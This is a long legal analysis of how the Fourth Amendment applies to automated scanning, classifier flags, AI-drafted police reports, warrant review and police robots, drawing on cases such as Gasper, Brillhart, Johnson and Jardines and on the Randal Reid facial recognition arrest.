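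The trial judge suppressed the evidence, partly because no person at Snapchat had "eyeballed" the video and partly because of doubts about MD5, an older hashing method in which two different files can share a value. The detective had testified that Snapchat's software did not use MD5 and that, in his experience, such matches had never turned out to be wrong. An appeals court reversed, holding that Gasper had no reasonable expectation of privacy in the video. The state's highest court left that question open and upheld the reversal under the private search doctrine alone, because it found virtual certainty. That finding rested on one detective's experience with a program that measures resemblance, which is weaker support than the mathematics of an exact match.

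Two justices rejected the private search reasoning. Courthouse News reports that Justice Dallet thought the majority had misapplied the doctrine and weakened the Fourth Amendment, though she would have admitted the evidence because the police had acted in good faith. Justice Crawford would have excluded the video but not the files on the phone. In her view, Snapchat's report gave the police probable cause for a warrant even if nobody had watched the video.

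Crawford's opinion suggests that a warrant requirement would burden the police little, since the match itself usually gives them enough to obtain one. Justice Rebecca Bradley had objected at oral argument that if an officer can look first and the image turns out to be a lawful cartoon, the matter ends there, but if the officer can't, the police will get a warrant for the house and go through every laptop and drawer. Having a person check the machine's work early does have this advantage, but that doesn't justify looking without a warrant, because the police could ask a judge for one to open only that file.

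Gasper asked the US Supreme Court to review the decision in April 2026. *Michael Joseph Gasper, Petitioner v. Wisconsin* (2026), the Court's docket, shows that the state waived its right to respond and that the Justices then asked it for a response. Kaul and colleagues conceded that courts were divided but argued that this was the wrong case for settling the question, because Gasper had not yet been convicted and the files from his phone would probably remain in evidence even if he won. The Justices were due to discuss the petition on 28 September. They did not grant it in the Court's *Order List* (2026) of 5 October or in its list of 13 October, so they have probably refused to hear the case. For now, federal agents in California generally need a warrant to open a file that Google's software has matched, but agents in Florida do not.

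Another case could make this dispute less important. In May 2026 the Seventh Circuit held that Adam Blocker had given up his Fourth Amendment rights in stored files by accepting a company's terms of service. If that is right, the police may open such files whether or not anyone has looked at them. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Blocker's lawyers, Fidell, Hardwicke and colleagues (2026), argue that the ruling cannot stand after *Chatrie*, in which the Supreme Court rejected the idea that phone users surrender their location data to the police by sharing it with Google.

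### A file that no person has seen

The Eleventh Circuit tied its ruling to how Google matches files. It noted that, "at least as Google employs it", hash matching does not entirely replace human review, because an employee has already looked at the same file and decided what it shows.

A classifier makes that decision itself. It is a program trained on many labelled examples to estimate how likely a new image is to belong to some category. A language model that can process images can also describe a picture in words. If either program flags a photograph taken this morning, no employee has ever judged that photograph or any copy of it. The computer has not saved anyone from repeating a decision, so the main argument in *Brillhart* no longer applies.

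The argument from accuracy might still apply if the program were good enough, but it would have to be very accurate when illegal files are rare. Suppose a company scans a billion files, of which 10,000 are illegal, and its classifier catches 99 percent of these while wrongly flagging one lawful file in every thousand. It will flag 9,900 illegal files and about a million lawful ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred will be correct. If it wrongly flags only one lawful file in a million, there will be about 1,000 false alarms, and roughly 91 percent of its flags will be correct. That is ample for probable cause, but it is hard to call it virtual certainty.

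Prosecutors could also point to the drug test in *Jacobsen*. A classifier that reports only "illegal" or "not illegal" reveals as little as a chemical test that reports only "cocaine" or "not cocaine". This is a reasonable defence of the scan, but it does not cover the officer who then opens the file. If the classifier was wrong, the officer may be looking at a photograph a parent took of a sick child to show a doctor.

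Courts that follow the envelope cases would presumably require a warrant here too, however accurate the classifier. Prosecutors would find *Gasper* easier to extend than *Brillhart*. The Wisconsin court wrote that PhotoDNA "scanned, opened, and flagged" the video, which treats the software as having opened it just as an employee would. On that view, an earlier human viewing is helpful evidence of accuracy, but the private search could be complete without it.

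Companies can avoid the problem by having an employee view a file before reporting it. In *State v. Rauch Sharak*, another Wisconsin case about abuse images, a Google employee had viewed all four flagged files before reporting them, and the defendant conceded that the police went no further than Google had. Whether a suspect can challenge an officer's first look at a file may therefore depend on whether the company had enough reviewers at the time.

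### When a company searches for the government

Andreas Rauch Sharak argued instead that Google was working for the government, which would have made Google's own search subject to the Fourth Amendment. The Wisconsin Supreme Court explained in *State of Wisconsin v. Andreas W. Rauch Sharak* that a private party becomes an "instrument or agent" of the government if officials are sufficiently involved in the search. Courts consider all the circumstances, including whether the police started, encouraged or joined in the search and whether the private party had its own reasons for searching. No single factor decides the question, and the defendant has the burden of proof.

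In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the US Supreme Court held that railroads were acting for the government when they tested their workers for alcohol and drugs. Federal rules authorised the tests, overrode conflicting state laws, prevented workers from refusing and barred the companies from bargaining the tests away. In a Wisconsin case, *Payano-Roman*, hospital staff gave laxatives to a suspect who had swallowed a bag that police believed contained heroin. The court treated this as a government search because police stayed with him throughout and an officer helped administer the laxatives.

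Google's scanning looked different to the Wisconsin judges because no officer took part until Google had sent its report, and the company had a business reason to keep such material off its services. Rauch Sharak pointed out that the national center had supplied a list of known files, but the court thought that providing a tool was too remote to count as joining the search. He also relied on two federal statutes. One requires companies to report abuse images they discover, though it expressly does not require them to scan. The other protects companies from liability when they remove offensive material in good faith. The court accepted that these laws might encourage scanning, but found that this was not enough. It noted that other courts had reached the same result "seemingly without exception".

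This reasoning depends heavily on the statutory disclaimer. A law that ordered companies to scan would make them look much more like the railroads in *Skinner* and could put the evidence from every scan at risk. Under current law, a company does not have to scan but must report whatever it finds, so the government receives the reports without being responsible for the search.

The test also doesn't account for scale. The Federal Express employees opened one parcel because a forklift had damaged it, and such accidents could expose only a small share of parcels to inspection. Software can inspect every customer's files continuously. Yet courts ask the same questions about Google as they would about Federal Express, all of which concern the company's relationship with the police.

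*Reconsidering Two US Constitutional Doctrines* (2024), a chapter in a book on human–robot interaction, proposes that the Fourth Amendment no longer be limited to government action. The amendment states that the people's right to be secure "shall not be violated", without specifying by whom. The chapter argues that neither the amendment's text nor its history limits it to state agents, and that it should also protect people from private surveillance, "whether human or robotic". One of its examples is Amazon's Ring, a doorbell with an internet-connected camera. In 2019 journalists revealed that Amazon had arranged for hundreds of police agencies to get access to Ring recordings without a court order or the owners' explicit permission.

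The chapter also argues against the idea that Fourth Amendment rights are purely personal, which helps defendants in the hash cases. In *United States v. Payner* (1980), tax agents had private investigators take a Bahamian banker's briefcase while he was at dinner with one of them, and copied the papers inside. The Supreme Court called this possibly criminal but let prosecutors use the papers against one of the bank's customers, because neither the briefcase nor the papers belonged to him. It is consistent, though unattractive, to hold both that another customer's loss of privacy cannot count against a defendant in the hash cases and that the banker's loss could not help the defendant in *Payner*.

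If the amendment applied to companies, judges would have to decide for themselves which private scans are reasonable, from virus checks to doorbell cameras, because a company cannot apply for a search warrant. Legislatures are better placed to write such detailed rules. The chapter argues, however, that Congress has usually waited for the courts to act first, as when it passed a wiretapping law in 1968, the year after *Katz*, and that constitutional rights should not depend on whether legislators get round to protecting them.

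### Measuring a search by what people see

Orin Kerr, a law professor at Stanford, offers a more modest way to deal with government scanning. In *Data Scanning and the Fourth Amendment*, Kerr (2026) asks how large a search is when investigators run a filter through a huge database and get back a short list. One could measure it by the size of the database, the filter's settings or the results. The choice can decide a case, because a small search ordinarily needs a warrant, while a limitless one is unconstitutional even with one.

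Kerr would look mainly at what information the filter's settings expose to human observation, directly or by implication. The amount of data scanned does not matter in itself. Reading the list of results is not enough, because an empty list can also be revealing. If the police ask a hotel chain whether a certain guest stayed on Friday and get no results, they have learned something about that guest. In *Final Version, "Data Scanning and the Fourth Amendment"* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026), Kerr suggested that *Chatrie* might settle the question, but the Court decided the case without doing so.

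Kerr still treats stored files as protected. The *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae* in *Chatrie* compares online storage to a rented locker, whose contents remain private even though the company owns the locker. His article adds a way to tell when somebody has looked inside.

The same measure gives a principled reason to treat exact matches differently from classifier flags in private scanning. People who see an exact match learn that the file is a copy of one whose contents they already know, so the match exposes those contents by implication. A classifier's flag exposes only an estimate of what the file contains, so an officer who then opens the file learns what it shows for the first time.

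### Acting on data that nobody reads

American intelligence agencies have had to apply a similar distinction to their own databases. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets them collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies and networks without a separate warrant for each target. They inevitably also collect messages from Americans in contact with those targets. Before searching this material, an analyst must have a foreign-intelligence purpose, choose search terms that are not too broad and record a factual justification. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reviews the agencies' procedures.

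*Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* (2026), a note in the *Texas Law Review*, examines how that court has dealt with automation. In 2023 the court approved rules that let the National Security Agency's software identify, label and organise messages without this counting as a search of the database. In 2024 it approved a CIA system that processes messages as they arrive but returns information only when an analyst makes a query. The details are secret, but the note suggests that these tools probably resemble search engines built on language models, which convert every document into a list of numbers representing its meaning before anyone enters a query. When an analyst does enter one, the engine converts it in the same way and finds the documents whose numbers are closest.

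The court considered this less intrusive than having a person read the messages, and the note agrees. Under the note's "human observability" test, what happens inside the machine needs no special scrutiny until the machine makes private information observable to people. The note would also apply this test to AI. It reports that Kerr, by contrast, exempts AI queries from his own analysis because nobody can see how the model reaches its answers.

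But software can harm people without showing their messages to anyone. The court gave the example of a program that adds an American to the no-fly list based on messages that no official has read. The National Security Agency's rules deny the "processing" exemption to software that makes "affirmative use" of the information, even when no person inspects it.

The note argues that its theory covers this example because an addition to the no-fly list is itself observable. But that changes the test from whether anyone observes the messages to whether anyone observes the consequences of scanning them. The traveller learns at the airport that she cannot board, but neither she nor the airline learns what her messages said. The software's use of the messages harmed her, and the rule about affirmative use describes that harm more directly than any rule about observation.

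Other uses are harder to notice. A program that ranks messages determines which ones an analyst reads first and which nobody reads. It may put one person's messages at the top for months without that person or the analyst knowing why. The ranking has already influenced whom the government investigates by the time somebody retrieves the information, although the note treats information inside the system as inert until then.

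For now, analysts remain in charge of queries because a query requires a factual justification. According to the note, current AI systems probably couldn't supply one without first looking in the protected database. This safeguard seems weak, since an AI agent with access to an ordinary case file could use the facts in it to write a justification before running any search.

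## Who swears to a warrant and who reviews it

To get a search warrant, a police officer who suspects someone swears to the facts behind the suspicion, usually in a written statement called an affidavit. A judge, or a junior judicial officer called a magistrate, then reads the affidavit and decides whether the facts amount to probable cause. Software can already flag suspects and help write affidavits, and it could plausibly do the judge's reading too.

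### Why officers do not approve their own searches

In *Johnson v. United States* (1948), police in Seattle followed a tip to a hotel, smelled burning opium outside a room and went in without a warrant. The Supreme Court accepted that the smell might have persuaded a magistrate to issue one, but still reversed the conviction. Justice Jackson wrote that a "neutral and detached magistrate" must draw the inferences from the evidence, rather than an officer engaged in "the often competitive enterprise of ferreting out crime".

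The Court has required little of magistrates. In *Shadwick v. City of Tampa* (1972), the Justices unanimously allowed municipal court clerks who were not lawyers to issue arrest warrants for breaches of city ordinances. Whoever issues a warrant must be neutral and detached and "capable of determining whether probable cause exists". The clerks worked for the court, under a judge's supervision and apart from the police, and they could judge whether someone was probably drunk without a law degree. The Court was stricter about neutrality in *Connally v. Georgia* (1977), where it rejected a system that paid a justice of the peace five dollars for each warrant issued and nothing for a refusal.

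The oath makes the officer answerable for the facts, and a deliberate lie under oath is perjury. Officers can repeat what other people told them, but under *Franks v. Delaware* (1978) they must believe the information or have good reason to accept it as true. If a defendant proves that an officer lied or was reckless about the truth, the court strikes out the false statement and voids the warrant if what remains does not show probable cause. Lower courts generally treat misleading omissions the same way.

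### Suspicion from a dog or a program

Police acted on suspicions they could not fully explain long before they had computers. A drug dog's handler, for example, does not know exactly what the dog has smelled. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), a dog named Aldo alerted at the door of Clayton Harris's truck. The officer searched the truck and found ingredients for making methamphetamine, none of which Aldo had been trained to detect. The officer stopped Harris again while he was out on bail. Aldo alerted again, but the officer found nothing.

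Florida's highest court required records of how often Aldo, a drug-detection dog, had been wrong on the street. The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected that requirement. It held that good results in certification or training are normally enough reason to trust a dog's alert, though a defendant may challenge the training or question the handler. The Court reasoned that street records can mislead because when an officer finds nothing, the dog may have been wrong or may have smelled drugs that somebody had since removed. Controlled tests avoid this problem because the trainers know where the drugs are.

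By that reasoning, a judge could rely on properly tested software even if nobody can explain how it works. But the tests have to resemble the way the software is used. A dog sniffs one car at a time, while a facial recognition program compares a picture with a whole database. With that many comparisons, even a very low error rate can produce many false matches, as with the scanning of customers' files.

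A judge also learns only one thing from a dog's alert, that the dog probably smelled drugs, and can weigh that alongside the other facts. Some software is equally limited. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) describes a number-plate system that lets police search for a "white F-150 with a ladder in the back". The officer starts with a description and can check the resulting picture for a ladder.

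In a 2016 article, the law professor Michael Rich used the term "automated suspicion algorithms" for programs that score people by how likely they are to be committing a crime. These programs learn from government data which combinations of innocent-looking conduct tend to go with crime. In Rich's account, they infer suspicion from facts, which only people had done before. Rich argued that a score alone cannot be enough, because the law requires officers to consider all the circumstances and a program uses only what is in its data. For example, a program might flag a man for visiting six pharmacies in an afternoon, when an officer could see that he was driving a delivery van.

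Ric Simmons was more hopeful in *Quantifying Criminal Procedure* (2016). Simmons thought accurate predictions could reduce searches of innocent people, but only if three conditions were met. The programs must not rely on race or other improper factors. Facts about the particular suspect must be considered, either within the program or afterwards. Courts must put numbers on probable cause and on reasonable suspicion, the lower standard for a brief stop.

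The last condition would be hard to meet. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (De Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) describes a 1982 survey that asked 166 judges how certain they had to be to find probable cause. Their answers ranged from 10 to 90 percent. In a 2016 survey of 124 judges, the average was just under 50 percent, but the answers again varied widely. If a program estimated a 40 percent chance that a suspect was guilty, whether the police got a warrant would depend on which judge reviewed the application.

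Melanie Reid (2017), in *Rethinking the Fourth Amendment in the Age of Supercomputers*, imagines a patrol robot, Officer Joe Roboto, and argues that defendants should be able to seek suppression of its evidence as they can with a human officer's. That is fair, but a suppression hearing usually depends on asking the officer what happened and why it seemed suspicious. Someone would have to answer those questions on the robot's behalf, and an engineer who was not at the scene might know how the program works in general without knowing why it stopped a particular driver.

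An officer should be able to cite a score without knowing the grounds for it if someone can tell the judge which facts went into it and how often the program has been right at this kind of task. The closest existing rule, which concerns police bulletins, supports this. Under *Whiteley v. Warden* (1971), an officer may arrest someone on another department's bulletin without knowing the reasons behind it, but the arrest is lawful only if the officers who issued the bulletin had probable cause. A judge who isn't told the facts behind a score and the program's record is merely accepting the program's conclusion, and *Johnson* does not allow judges to do that even with an experienced detective's conclusion.

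### The arrest of Randal Reid

In June 2022, thieves used a stolen credit card to buy more than $12,500 worth of designer handbags at a consignment shop in Metairie, Louisiana. Andrew Bartholomew, a detective with the Jefferson Parish Sheriff's Office, had pictures from the shop's cameras. A facial recognition search pointed to Randal Reid, a Black man who lived in Georgia and said he had never been to Louisiana.

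Bartholomew, the detective, applied for an arrest warrant, which requires the same oath and review. According to Reid's lawsuit, as Fortune (2023) reported, Bartholomew swore that a "credible source" had identified Reid and that Reid's driving licence photograph appeared to match the man in the video. Bartholomew did not mention facial recognition, and a judge signed the warrant.

On the day after Thanksgiving, a police officer in Georgia ran the number plate of Reid's car through a database, found warrants from Louisiana and arrested him. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error* reports that a second detective had relied on Bartholomew's identification of Reid for one of the warrants, which came from Baton Rouge and concerned another handbag theft. Reid spent six days in jail before his lawyer persuaded the sheriff's office that he did not look enough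 like the man in the video. Phone records later placed him in Georgia at the time of the theft.

The first mistake was the software's false match, which was a known risk. Reid's *Complaint for Damages* (2023) quotes a warning from Clearview AI, the company believed to have supplied the program, that its results are "indicative and not definitive". The complaint also quotes police rules in New York and New Orleans under which a match alone does not establish probable cause. If the detective had mentioned the software, the judge could have asked what other evidence there was. According to the complaint, the identification had no other source.

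Reid's licence photograph added very little evidence, because the program had already picked him out for his resemblance to the man in the video. A detective who compares the two images is repeating the software's comparison, probably less well. The complaint cites research finding that people without special training judge such matches wrongly about half the time.

The oath failed first because it did not give the judge the most important fact. The judge's review also failed, on a point that courts had settled decades earlier. In *Illinois v. Gates* (1983), the Supreme Court gave examples of affidavits that give a magistrate too little information. In one, an officer cited "reliable information from a credible person" that there was heroin in a house. Bartholomew's "credible source" was hardly more informative. Even a judge who assumed the source was an ordinary human informant should have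 asked who it was and how it knew.

Biometric Update adds that the sheriff's office had obtained and later recalled warrants for two other people over the same theft. The same judge had signed those too, again based on "a credible source". In January 2023 a deputy chief reminded the force that it needed more than a facial recognition match to make an arrest. Fortune reports that, according to the lawsuit, officers had been told this before.

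Suppression could not help Reid, because there was no trial from which to exclude evidence. He had to sue, and in May 2025 he accepted $200,000 from the sheriff's office, which admitted no fault. *Fourth Amendment Anti-Theory*, a review of Orin Kerr's book *The Digital Fourth Amendment*, opens with Reid's arrest. Most of the stories in the book are about police who caught the right person, because most Fourth Amendment rulings come from guilty defendants trying to keep evidence out. Judges may see too few of the software's mistakes to know how common they are.

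### Signing what software wrote

Bartholomew presumably knew where the identification had come from. Officers who use software to write their reports may be less sure which statements are their own. Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, began selling a program called Draft One in 2024. It transcribes the audio from an officer's camera and uses a language model to turn the transcript into a draft report. The officer fills in the gaps, corrects the draft and signs it. Affidavits often draw on police reports.

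This saves time, but it changes what the signature means. An officer who writes a report has to remember what happened and choose words for it. With a fluent draft, the officer only has to look for mistakes, and may not notice that the program has left out a gesture or turned a guess into a statement. Months later, in court, the officer's memory may come mainly from the draft. If a defence lawyer finds a mistake, the officer can blame the software, which is a problem for a system that relies on one person answering for the facts.

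Prosecutors in King County, Washington, told police in 2024 that they would not accept reports written with AI. Legislatures have preferred to require disclosure. Utah passed a law in 2025 requiring a notice on reports that contain AI-generated text and a certification that the officer has checked them. California's SB 524, which Governor Newsom signed in October 2025 and which took effect in January 2026, also requires disclosure, and the officer must sign to confirm that the report's facts are true. It goes further than Utah's law by requiring the department to keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the final report, along with a record of who used the program and which recordings it drew on.

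The signature adds little, since officers already had to tell the truth. Keeping the first draft is more useful, because it lets a defence lawyer compare it with the final version. If the officer changed nothing in a long draft, the lawyer can ask how carefully the officer read it. EFF complained in 2025 that Draft One did not keep its drafts, which made that comparison impossible.

But the California law covers police reports, and a magistrate deciding on a warrant reads an affidavit. An officer who copies paragraphs from a report into an affidavit can easily omit the notice. The notice would help the magistrate more than almost anyone else, because the magistrate has only a few minutes to decide and nobody is there to argue the other side.

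### How closely judges were reading

It is fairer to compare software with real judges than with an ideal judge who weighs every line. De Figueiredo and colleagues measured how long real judges take to decide warrant applications, using Utah's electronic warrant system, which records to the second when a judge opens an application and when the judge decides it. They obtained records of 33,465 applications that more than 3,200 officers sent to nearly 120 judges between March 2017 and January 2020.

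The median review of a warrant application took three minutes and three seconds, and judges finished one in ten within about a minute. Excluding applications that officers withdrew, judges approved 93 percent at the first attempt and 98 percent eventually, or 90 and 97 percent if withdrawals count as failures. The median refusal took almost seven minutes, compared with less than three for approvals. This suggests that judges expected to approve and slowed down only when something looked wrong.

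One judge took 46 seconds to approve a night-time raid in which officers could enter without knocking. The officer's reasons ran to nearly 2,700 words, so the judge would have had to read about 3,500 words a minute to finish them. The average adult reads 238. Another judge spent 39 seconds on an application to search a phone. The resulting warrant let the police seize "a rose gold iPhone with a clear case and broken screen protector" without naming its owner.

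In an earlier investigation by The Salt Lake Tribune (2018), court officials gave innocent reasons for quick reviews. A judge may have read and refused an earlier version, or an officer may have sent several applications with the same facts. De Figueiredo and colleagues tested these explanations. When they counted only first submissions, the median review time rose by two seconds. Leaving out nearly identical applications also made little difference.

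The Utah judiciary still disputes the findings. In KSL NewsRadio's *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants* (2026), it says it warned the researchers about inaccurate data and that its own figures show an average of about 12 minutes. The two results may be closer than they seem, because the judiciary reports an average, which a few files left open for hours can raise, while the study's three minutes is a median. The study's own average was nearly 23 minutes, which fell to about nine after the researchers removed 17 extreme cases. The median is a better guide to the time spent on an ordinary application.

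A quick decision can still be right. The researchers read 231 randomly chosen approved applications and thought most of them were justified, though several had very thin support. In one case, officers who had found a stolen gun under a car seat got permission to take DNA from two people without explaining what the DNA would show. The researchers could not read the refused applications, because the state does not keep them, and nobody knows how many of the 33,465 applications should have been refused. Máximo Langer, who reviewed the study for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, thinks other states probably have the same problems.

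Computers do not seem to have caused the haste. When researchers observed 84 warrant proceedings in 1980, long before electronic applications, the median length was two minutes and twelve seconds. Magistrates apparently hurried the neutral review that *Johnson* requires even when the officer was in the room.

### What the trouble of applying prevents

A high approval rate may also mean that the requirement is working, because officers who know that a judge will read their applications have a reason not to submit weak ones. De Figueiredo and colleagues accept that this may explain much of their result, since officers gain nothing from writing applications that judges will refuse or that another court will later overturn.

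The effort of applying for a warrant has a similar effect. Tech Policy Press argues that when officers had to go to a judge and answer questions, they applied only when they were fairly sure of finding something. This effort was one of Surden's latent constraints, a protection that nobody had designed, and electronic applications have removed much of it. In Utah, officers choose a template that already contains the standard wording and send the application from a computer.

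Warrant applications in Utah rose from about 27 a day in 2017 to 37 a day in 2019. This fits the argument but does not prove it, because Utah had used the electronic system since 2008, officers had more phones and online accounts to search, and a 2019 state law required warrants for more kinds of data. A language model that wrote affidavits from case files would further reduce the effort of applying. Judges would then have more applications to read, and even those with weak cases would probably look well written.

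The deterrent also depends on some chance that a judge will refuse. Some Utah judges approved nearly every warrant application, while others in the same district approved less than 80 percent. Several officers told the researchers that they had held applications back until a more favourable judge came on duty.

### Could a program be the magistrate?

A program might meet the *Shadwick* standard better than one would expect. The Court required capability, not legal training, and a current language model can read 2,700 words in seconds and flag a warrant that doesn't specify whose phone it covers. Utah uses some judges without law degrees. In the study, the odds of approval were about 60% lower with a legally trained judge than with an untrained one, though only eight of the judges had no law degree and the researchers do not claim that training was the cause. The minimum standard in *Shadwick*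 may therefore already allow magistrates who are too easily satisfied.

Neutrality is harder to establish. A program has no personal ties to the police and does not face re-election, but somebody has to choose it, set it up and pay for it. If the police or a company that depended on police contracts did so, the arrangement would have much the same fault as Georgia's five-dollar fee. The Tampa clerks were acceptable partly because they worked under a judge. A court would need similar control over the program, including the power to inspect its decisions and replace it.

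Even a neutral program could be easy to exploit. An officer who wants a lenient human judge has to wait for a change of shift, but an officer with access to the same program, or a similar one, could try different wordings until one passed. Drafting software could automate this. One application in the Utah data was submitted seventeen times.

Having software check affidavits before a judge reads them would be safer. The software could flag a missing address, an unnamed crime or a source described only as credible, and a judge would still decide. But judges might then read even less closely, a general risk when people review a machine's work. De Figueiredo and colleagues suggest having other judges audit a random sample of decisions and telling judges the results of searches they approved. Either measure would also help with human magistrates.

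The officer's role would be harder to give to a machine. The Fourth Amendment requires warrants to be supported by "Oath or affirmation", and a program cannot commit perjury or go to prison for it. A person must therefore sign the affidavit, even if software generated the suspicion, wrote the text and checked it for the judge.

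## Robots at the door: entry, consent and force

Police go to homes to carry out search warrants. They also go without warrants to ask questions, to ask to look around, or because someone inside is in danger. Sometimes they now send a machine in first. Hoodline (2026) reports that in a Denver drug and weapons case, a police pilot flew a drone around the inside of a house before the tactical team went in, and a man inside surrendered.

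### Up the path

By custom, any visitor may walk up to a front door and knock without express permission. In *Florida v. Jardines* (2013), the Supreme Court called this custom an implied licence and held that police officers share it. Justice Scalia wrote that a visitor may come up the front path, knock and wait briefly, but must then leave unless invited to stay. Officers in Miami had brought a drug-sniffing dog onto Joelis Jardines's porch. The Court held, five to four, that this was a search, because the porch is part of the home and the licence does not cover hunting for evidence there.

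A police robot can approach a front door as a visitor would, but like the drug-sniffing dog in *Florida v. Jardines*, it can detect things an officer's eyes and ears cannot. *Regulating Police Robots* (Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari, 2023) lists thermal cameras, microphones and radar among the equipment such robots can carry. A robot also has to sense its surroundings just to find the door. Kaminski, in *Robots in the Home* (2015), reads *Jardines* as a guide to machines that have permission to be somewhere but not to record there. On that reading, a robot could come up the path and knock, but its operator would exceed its permission to approach by switching on the thermal camera.

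The licence in *Jardines* depended on the visitor's purpose as well as on custom. Customs change, and householders who get parcels from delivery robots will have less reason to object to a robot on the path. But they can accept those deliveries without inviting robots to inspect the house.

### Over the threshold

The Supreme Court has called physical entry of the home the "chief evil" at which the Fourth Amendment is aimed. Farb's *North Carolina Court of Appeals Finds Exigent Circumstances to Enter Home* quotes that line in explaining why police ordinarily need a warrant to go in. A robot that rolls through the door should count as a physical entry even if every officer stays outside. In *Jones*, the FBI intruded on Jones's property by attaching a device to his car, although no agent sat in it. In *Silverman v. United States* (1961), police pushed a microphone on a spike into the wall of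 a house until it touched a heating duct, and the Court found that they had intruded on the home. In *Kyllo*, the thermal imaging case, the Court repeated that even "a fraction of an inch" was too far, and a drone in the hallway has gone much further than that.

No American court seems to have ruled on whether a police robot or indoor drone that enters a home carries out a search. The nearest decision, the Sixth Circuit's *O'Brien v. City of Grand Rapids* (1994), concerns police use of mirrors. A court officer was having a man's truck towed to pay a debt when the man appeared in his doorway with a rifle, then shut himself inside. Police surrounded the house. More than four hours later, an officer tried to look into the living room with mirrors, but the window was too dirty, and the officer returned with a sledgehammer.

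The police chief testified that the officers had not needed a warrant because they only wanted to know where the man was and did not intend to search the house. Police usually want the same information from an indoor drone. On appeal, the police conceded that using the mirrors had been a search but argued that an emergency excused it. The court disagreed because the man could not escape, had no hostage and had done nothing to the officers for hours. Because of the concession, the judges did not have to decide whether looking in with a device is a search, but a drone that flies through the rooms is more clearly a search than a mirror at the window frame.

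The police in Grand Rapids also made the situation more dangerous. When the officer broke more of the window to look in a third time, the man fired about ten shots. A police marksman later shot him in the neck, paralysing him. A machine coming through the window might frighten a disturbed person just as badly.

Courts disagree about how long an emergency lasts. The Ninth Circuit (2009) held that police in San Jose did not need a warrant to arrest a drunk man after a standoff of more than twelve hours in which he had pointed a rifle at them. After a similarly long standoff in Michigan, the Sixth Circuit held that officers had time to get a warrant before firing tear gas into the house, since they had time to get snacks, Courthouse News reported. Robots should strengthen the Sixth Circuit's view. Reid describes how police in Colorado sent two robots into the home of a man they believed to be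 drunk and armed with a high-powered rifle, and waited for video before going in to arrest him. Officers who can wait for video can usually also contact a judge. Judges in the Utah study took a median of about three minutes to review a warrant application.

Police should not wait for a warrant when someone inside may be badly hurt, and the law does not require them to. In *Case v. Montana* (January 2026), the Supreme Court unanimously held that officers can enter a home in an emergency without probable cause if they reasonably believe an occupant needs help (Howe, *Court finds police properly entered man's home despite absence of a warrant*). Police could send in a robot on the same ground, for instance to check whether someone who has stopped answering is still breathing. The robot's operator should then look for the person and not search through drawers.

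### Announcing a machine

Police with a warrant must usually knock and announce themselves before entering a home. In *Wilson v. Arkansas* (1995), officers with a warrant found Sharlene Wilson's front door open, went in through an unlocked screen door and announced themselves only as they entered. The Supreme Court held that the common-law duty to knock and announce is part of what makes a search reasonable. Officers may skip it if they have good reason to suspect that announcing themselves would be dangerous or pointless, or would give someone time to destroy evidence.

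The Court later said that the duty keeps a startled resident from attacking the people coming in, saves the door from being broken, and gives the people inside a chance to get out of bed and dress. Only the first of these protections changes much when a robot goes in, because a resident who shoots a drone destroys equipment instead of injuring an officer. A robot can still break a window, and its camera records people who are still in bed.

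By the same logic, danger to officers is a poor reason for sending in a robot unannounced. Isaacs and colleagues turn this into a general test. Rules that restrain the police exist to prevent harm to the public, and an arbitrary search is just as harmful when a robot carries it out. Other rules give the police extra freedom because their work is dangerous. These lose most of their justification when a robot goes in and the officer stays in a van down the street. After an arrest in a home, for example, police may look through nearby rooms for anyone who might attack them. Isaacs and colleagues would perhaps allow a robot to do so only if there was reason to believe other people were there.

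This test works better than simply dividing rules into those about effects and those about actors. The right to search those rooms is a rule about the actor, but using a robot removes the reason for the right rather than making it impossible or hard to apply. A legislature that replaced "officer" with "officer or robot" throughout its statutes would keep powers that were no longer needed.

The timing of a drone's flight also matters, because if a sweep like the one in Denver is the start of the search, officers have to announce themselves before the drone goes in. Police may be tempted to treat the sweep as preparation instead. In a report on police robot dogs, CJTTEC notes that an association of tactical officers came out against many no-knock searches in 2022, and expects this to encourage the use of robots. That would be welcome if officers knocked before sending the robot in, but otherwise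 they would still be making a no-knock entry, with a robot.

People whose homes the police enter without warning have only a limited remedy. In *Hudson v. Michigan* (2006), the Supreme Court held that a knock-and-announce violation does not require courts to suppress the evidence police find, so residents generally have to sue. Courts have allowed some of these lawsuits to proceed. The Institute for Justice's *Court Rules North Carolina Family's Lawsuit Can Move Forward* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a federal judge denied immunity to officers who had burst into the wrong house at midnight, less than a minute after arriving. The institute represents the family.

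### Asking permission

The test for a valid consent search comes from *Schneckloth v. Bustamonte* (1973). An officer stopped a car with a burned-out headlight and asked one of the six men inside for permission to search it. The man replied, "Sure, go ahead," and the police found stolen cheques under a seat. The Supreme Court held that consent must be voluntary, not the result of open or implied threats or pressure. Judges consider all the circumstances, including the person's age and education and how the police put the question. It helps the prosecution if the person knew they could refuse, but the police don't have to tell them so.

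Judges applying the test must imagine how free somebody felt, and they may be bad at this. Roseanna Sommers and Vanessa Bohns tested this in *The Voluntariness of Voluntary Consent* (2019). In a university laboratory, an experimenter asked people to unlock their phones and hand them over to be searched in another room, and 100 of 103 did so. When the researchers described the same request to a second group, most thought a reasonable person would refuse. A judge reading about a consent search is in much the same position as the second group. In a further experiment, telling people that they could refuse made no significant difference.

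The experimenter had no badge or gun, but was standing there waiting for an answer, and most people find it awkward to refuse someone to their face. If that awkwardness explains most of the result, people might refuse a robot more often.

In a small study at the University of Manitoba in 2013, Cormier and colleagues asked people to rename computer files, a very dull job, and had either a person or a small humanoid robot urge them to continue whenever they wanted to stop. Of those urged by the person, 86 percent continued to the end of the 80 minutes, compared with 46 percent of those urged by the robot.

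*Piggybacking Robots* (Serena Booth and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment at a Harvard dormitory that students opened with key cards. A hidden researcher had a wheeled robot outside the entrance ask passers-by to let it in. Only 3 of 16 people walking alone agreed, but 10 of 14 groups did. When the robot carried food for an invented delivery company, 16 of 21 individuals let it in. Of eight individuals who thought it might be carrying a bomb, seven opened the door anyway. Researchers from Ghent University and the security company Kaspersky ran a similar test in 2019 at a secured building in Ghent, where about 40 percent of the staff let the robot through.

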